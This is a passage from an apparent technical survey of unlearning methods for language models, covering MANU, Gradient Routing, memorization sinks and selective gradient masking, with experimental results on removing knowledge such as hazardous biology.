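In all six cases the model lost at least as much of what it should have kept as of what it should have forgotten. A likely reason, at least for the partial erasures, is that facts about one person activate many of the same neurons, which brings the ratio close to 1. This overlap doesn't explain why MANU also failed to separate one group of people from another.

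These results only partly carry over to text-only models. A model that reads images can fail a question because it no longer recognizes the face, even if it still has the facts. When Guang and colleagues used gradient difference to erase everything about 30% of the people, Qwen's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with pictures fell from 60% to 14%, but its accuracy on similar questions in text rose slightly. Three of MANU's four measures also have no meaning without images. The ratio itself would work on text, but Liu and colleagues did not test it on text-only benchmarks.

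### Routing knowledge during training

All these methods have to find neurons after training has determined what they do. A developer could instead filter the unwanted material out of the training data, but filters make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data.

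In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) keep the unwanted material in the training data and control which weights learn from it. Before training, they add extra neurons to some layers. On selected words in the unwanted texts, they reduce the learning rate for the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that mainly the extra neurons learn. After training, they delete the extra neurons and briefly fine-tune the model to repair it.

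The first test used a model with 28 million parameters and a collection of children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. When all of those stories were labeled, filtering withstood retraining best. When some labels were missing, routing removed more knowledge than filtering, both before and after retraining on 64 forest stories. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of data routed.

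Cloud and colleagues explain the result for unlabeled stories by "absorption". Once the extra neurons can predict forest words, they also reduce the prediction error on unlabeled forest stories, which leaves less for the other neurons to learn. In a separate experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the running state. The words most closely aligned with that coordinate came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

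They also trained a model with 700 million parameters, routing 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. The table gives the model's loss, where higher means worse prediction. The last column gives the loss after 32 steps of repair on ordinary text and then retraining on two hazardous-biology examples.

| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
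|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deleting the neurons harmed the model's performance on ordinary text more than on biology, so the rest of the model evidently depended on them. The model became selectively worse at biology only after the repair, and by then its loss on biology was just 0.18 above the original level.

### Memorization sinks

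Ghosal and colleagues found the same dependence when they tried a similar scheme for repeated texts. Confining what the model learned from those texts to certain neurons made it worse at predicting text in general, because the other neurons were trained on less useful data. Removing the memorizing neurons made it worse still, because the two groups of neurons had adapted to each other during training. Ghosal and colleagues prove that this adaptation can happen even in a simple linear network.

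Their alternative lets the shared neurons learn from every text. Each text also has an identifier that switches on its own set of extra neurons, called memorization sinks, whenever the text appears. What the shared neurons memorize about one text tends to fade as they train on others. The sinks stay off for other texts, which protects them from this interference, so the memorized wording builds up there.

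Ghosal and colleagues trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters this way. Removing the sinks closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen texts, but some memorization remained. The model still predicted new text as well as a normally trained one. The method needs no labels for unwanted content, but it has to recognize when a text is repeated. It tolerated errors in up to 10% of the text identifiers.

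Relying on identifiers seriously limits the method's use for erasing facts. If a thousand documents give Ireland's capital, each has its own identifier, and the shared neurons can learn the fact because it is common to all of them. The sinks would store the documents' exact wording.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues address the dependence between the two parts more directly. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves some MLP neurons and attention heads in every block for the unwanted knowledge and treats three kinds of training data differently.

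| Training data | What the method does | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as unwanted | Runs the whole model but blocks updates to the ordinary weights | Reserved |
| Labeled as wanted | Runs the model with the reserved weights at zero | Ordinary |
| Unlabeled | Trains normally | Both |

Because the ordinary weights practice working without the reserved ones, zeroing the reserved weights at the end should do little harm.

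In a model with 64 million parameters trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons per block for Spanish. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabeled. With filtering, the model learned a good deal of Spanish even when only a small share of those stories was unlabeled. With masking, it learned less Spanish but was somewhat worse at English. Less Spanish leaked into the ordinary weights as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but that range is far too small to predict the effect in a current model.

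A larger test trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject and labels from a real classifier. At the same level of general ability, the masked model contained less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking required about 6% more computation to reach a given level of general ability.

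The models were also slow to relearn the knowledge. The table shows how much biology text each model needed to return to the level of a normally trained model.

| Method | Tokens of biology text |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The model thus needed about as much text to relearn the subject as a model that had never seen the biology articles needed to learn it. None of the edits to finished models described earlier has passed a comparable test.

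### Why this requires a new model

Column zeroing assumes that a fact is stored in a small, known set of neurons that do little else. These training methods are meant to make that true. Because the developer chooses the neurons, finding them requires no attribution score. The wording of a later question also matters less, because labeled texts train the same reserved weights however they phrase a fact. However, the guarantee covers only labeled data. For unlabeled data, the separation depends on absorption, which researchers have so far shown only in small models.

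This doesn't help a developer who has already trained a model in the usual way. That model has no neurons reserved for biology, so zeroing 64 neurons per block might remove something unrelated. The developer would have to choose the subject beforehand and train a new model. That is feasible for a broad subject such as hazardous biology, but not for an address that someone asks to have removed after training. Shilov and colleagues mention one method that works on finished models, Redirection for Erasing Memory, which moves unwanted knowledge into newly added neurons but still has to remove it from the original ones.
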